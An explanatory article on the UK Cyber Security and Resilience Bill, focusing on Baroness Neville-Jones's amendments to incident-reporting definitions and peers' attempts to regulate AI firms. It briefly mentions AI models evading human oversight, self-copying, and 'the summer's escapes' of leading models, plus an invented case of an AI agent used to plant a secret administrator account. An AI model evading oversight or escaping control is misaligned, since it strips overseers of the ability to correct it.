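Under the 2018 rules, an operator of an essential service must report only incidents that significantly disrupt the service, and it has up to 72 hours to do so, as the law firm Travers Smith explains in *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Under the Bill, the operator must send a short notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a full report within 72 hours, both to the regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. Data centres and managed service providers must also warn customers the incident is likely to harm.

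The Commons passed the Bill on 16 June, and the Lords took it through Grand Committee in September. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December. It can become law once the two Houses agree on the text.

### Her two amendments

Both amendments are to clause 15, and UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) gives their wording. The first would replace "capable of having" with "likely to have" in the definition of an incident. An event would then count only if it was likely to have an adverse effect on the operation or security of a network, whereas the Bill requires only that it could have one. The second would delete "could have had" from the definition of a data centre incident, leaving incidents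 that have had, are having or are likely to have a significant impact.

Her explanatory statement says that the first change would bring the definition into line with the likelihood tests later in the Bill. According to Westminster Brief, when she moved it on 3 September she called it "in part a probing amendment" about what counts as an incident and when a company has to report one. The words "in part" suggest that she also thought the wording was too broad. She added that her amendment did not affect one she expected from the government. She may have meant Baroness Lloyd's proposal that operators consider whether an attacker had compromised any data relating to the service, not only its users' data.

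With no votes in Grand Committee, Neville-Jones needed the government's agreement. Nothing suggests that she got it.

### A hypothetical intruder

Suppose that someone uses an AI agent to find a weakness in a large British data centre. The agent sets up a secret administrator account and then does nothing. No data leaves the building and no service stops. Three weeks later an engineer notices the account. (This example is invented.)

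The Bill treats the secret administrator account as an incident because it could harm the data centre's systems, whereas under an old-style rule that covered only disruption, the operator would have nothing to report. Neville-Jones's wording would probably give the same result as the Bill. The definition covers harm to a system's security as well as its operation, and the account has already made the system less secure, so the engineer would not have to guess what the intruder was planning.

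Whether the operator has to report the incident depends on a separate test, which her second amendment would change. The Bill makes a data centre report an incident that "could have had" a significant impact, as this one plainly could. The amendment would remove those words, so the operator would have to decide whether a significant impact was likely. It surely is if the account is still open and seems to belong to a group known for sabotage. If the engineer closed the account before anyone used it, the danger may have passed, and the operator probably wouldn't have to report the incident.

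The hard case is in between, when the operator does not know who created the account or whether there are others. It would have 24 hours to decide. The word "likely" would give it little guidance, because English courts have read it as "more probable than not" in some laws and as "a real possibility" in others.

The AI agent makes no difference under either wording. In the Commons committee on 5 February, the Conservative frontbencher Ben Spencer proposed that operators of essential services should consider whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). His proposal was not in the Bill that reached the Lords.

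### Fewer reports or earlier warnings

Technology companies had been making Neville-Jones's point for months, and Spencer read out some of their evidence when the Commons committee returned to clause 15 on 10 February. The trade association techUK had said that any phishing email is technically "capable of" having a significant impact on an organisation with poor defences. It expected companies to report so many trivial events that regulators would miss the serious ones. Sanjana Mehta of ISC2, a professional body for cyber security, thought companies would over-report unless the government set clear thresholds. Banks and other firms that already report to several regulators also complained that the people filling in the forms are often the ones trying to deal with the attack.

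Kanishka Narayan, for the government, was more worried about incidents that go unreported. He gave the example of pre-positioning, in which a hostile actor has broken into a network and could later disrupt the supply of drinking water. The 2018 rules do not require this to be reported. He said that nobody would have to report a failed phishing email, because it was unlikely to have a significant impact, and that ministers would consult on thresholds for each sector.

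This answer is good for water companies, whose duty to report depends on what is likely, but weaker for data centres, whose test includes "could have had". Read literally, that wording covers a phishing email that nobody opened, because it could have had a significant impact if somebody had opened it. Narayan said that the government wanted to hear about near misses only from data centres, because so much of the economy depends on them. That justifies a broader duty, but hardly one that covers every unopened phishing email.

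Narayan's water example also supports Neville-Jones's case. If a test of likelihood covers an intruder waiting inside a water company, it should also cover one waiting inside a data centre. Her second amendment would then exclude only near misses from reporting. But some near misses are worth reporting, since an operator that finds a secret account in time can tell the NCSC how the intruder got in, and the same intruder may be inside other data centres. It might have been better to keep "could have had" but limit it to actual break-ins.

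Baroness Harding, who ran TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015, wanted more information about each incident. Her amendments would have required a final report within a month of the full notification, covering the likely cause and what the company had done about it. This is compatible with what Neville-Jones proposed, because regulators could receive reports on fewer incidents and still learn more from each one.

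Regulators would still need the staff to read incident reports. On 16 November the Lords National Resilience Committee called for wider cyber regulation and for regulators with enough resources to enforce it, as Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

### Was she going easy on companies?

In January Neville-Jones wanted companies to report more to the state, but in September she proposed that they report fewer cyber incidents. These positions are in some tension, because her January worry about AI doing unexpected things is a reason for the state to hear about problems before they cause harm, including near misses at data centres.

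A more favourable reading is that she wanted reports to be useful. If a company has to report every suspicious event, its board will probably treat reporting as a chore for the compliance department, and she had long complained that boards did not take responsibility for cyber security. Her amendments also did not change the 24-hour deadline, the penalties or the newly regulated sectors. This defence works well for the first amendment, which would mostly have tidied up a definition, but less well for the second, which would have removed some useful reports along with the useless ones.

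Baroness Morgan of Cotes and the crossbencher Baroness Kidron proposed the amendment closest to her complaint about boards. It would let regulators fine senior executives personally if their neglect led a company to break the rules. UK Parliament's list of 21 August does not include Neville-Jones among the amendment's signatories, but peers can support an amendment without signing it.

### Attempts to bring in AI firms

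At second reading the Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that AI did not seem to feature in the Bill, although it was making cyber attacks larger and more sophisticated. Several peers tried to add AI to the Bill.

Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the NIS Regulations cover, which include search engines. Lord Clement-Jones added his name to the probing amendment, which was meant to find out whether the existing definition already included large language models and AI agents. If it had become law, the larger providers of such systems would have had the same duties as search engines to manage security risks and report incidents. Lord Tarassenko proposed a milder requirement, that digital service providers relying on AI follow guidance from AISI.

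Kidron also proposed a list of "red lines". A provider would have to show that its AI product could not, for example, evade human oversight, copy itself in dangerous ways or attack critical infrastructure by itself. AISI would have to approve the product before anyone could offer it in Britain. This test would be extremely demanding because it is hard to prove that a model cannot do something, and given the summer's escapes, some leading models would probably have failed it.

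Clement-Jones and Kidron wanted ministers to have "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days of using the powers. Companies would have to hold regular exercises and install the equipment needed to obey, and could face criminal charges if they failed to comply. The clause also required reports every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligent AI. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) describes the proposal as a call for a kill switch, which Lord Markham had also wanted in January. Clement-Jones also proposed a clause headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers".

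The minister rejected bringing AI firms into the Bill's scope in September, but the government partly reversed its position on 19 October by tabling its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry. Smith, who opposed the clause, wrote that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. The developer of a model used by an energy company or a data centre could become a "critical supplier" under the Bill, wherever it was based.

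The government had also proposed a less direct power over AI products. Lloyd's amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* would let ministers order certain companies that provide or supply essential services to stop using a product that posed a risk to national security. A minister could presumably use this power against a foreign AI model without regulating its developer.

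A firm is therefore not covered merely because it makes AI, but the October clause could cover some AI firms through their customers. This did not satisfy the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which in November still listed the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in British AI regulation.

Neville-Jones is not known to have taken a side on any of this. Her name does not appear beside the amendments on AI products, red lines or last-resort powers in the August lists, and her known speeches in committee were on other subjects. In her January speech she did not ask for approval before release or for a power to shut systems down, so that speech is not a reliable guide to her position either.

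### Skills, small firms and security researchers

On 7 September Neville-Jones said she very much hoped the government would accept an amendment from the Liberal Democrat Baroness Northover, which she called practical and important. She was probably referring to one of two new clauses that Northover had tabled for that part of the Bill. One would have made the UK Cyber Security Council responsible for accrediting professionals, tracking shortages and auditing whether regulated companies employed qualified people, which would fit Neville-Jones's interest in audit. The other would have set up a free service, modelled partly on one in Australia, to help smaller regulated firms during and after an attack. That help would give them more reason to report attacks.

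Neville-Jones had spoken about security researchers earlier, on 7 January, in a debate on the Crime and Policing Bill. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, even for a researcher looking for a flaw in order to report it. She supported amendments on the subject from Clement-Jones and Lord Holmes, and welcomed signs that the government saw value in a statutory defence for such researchers. In July, Effingham complained that the cyber security bill did nothing to remove researchers' legal uncertainty.
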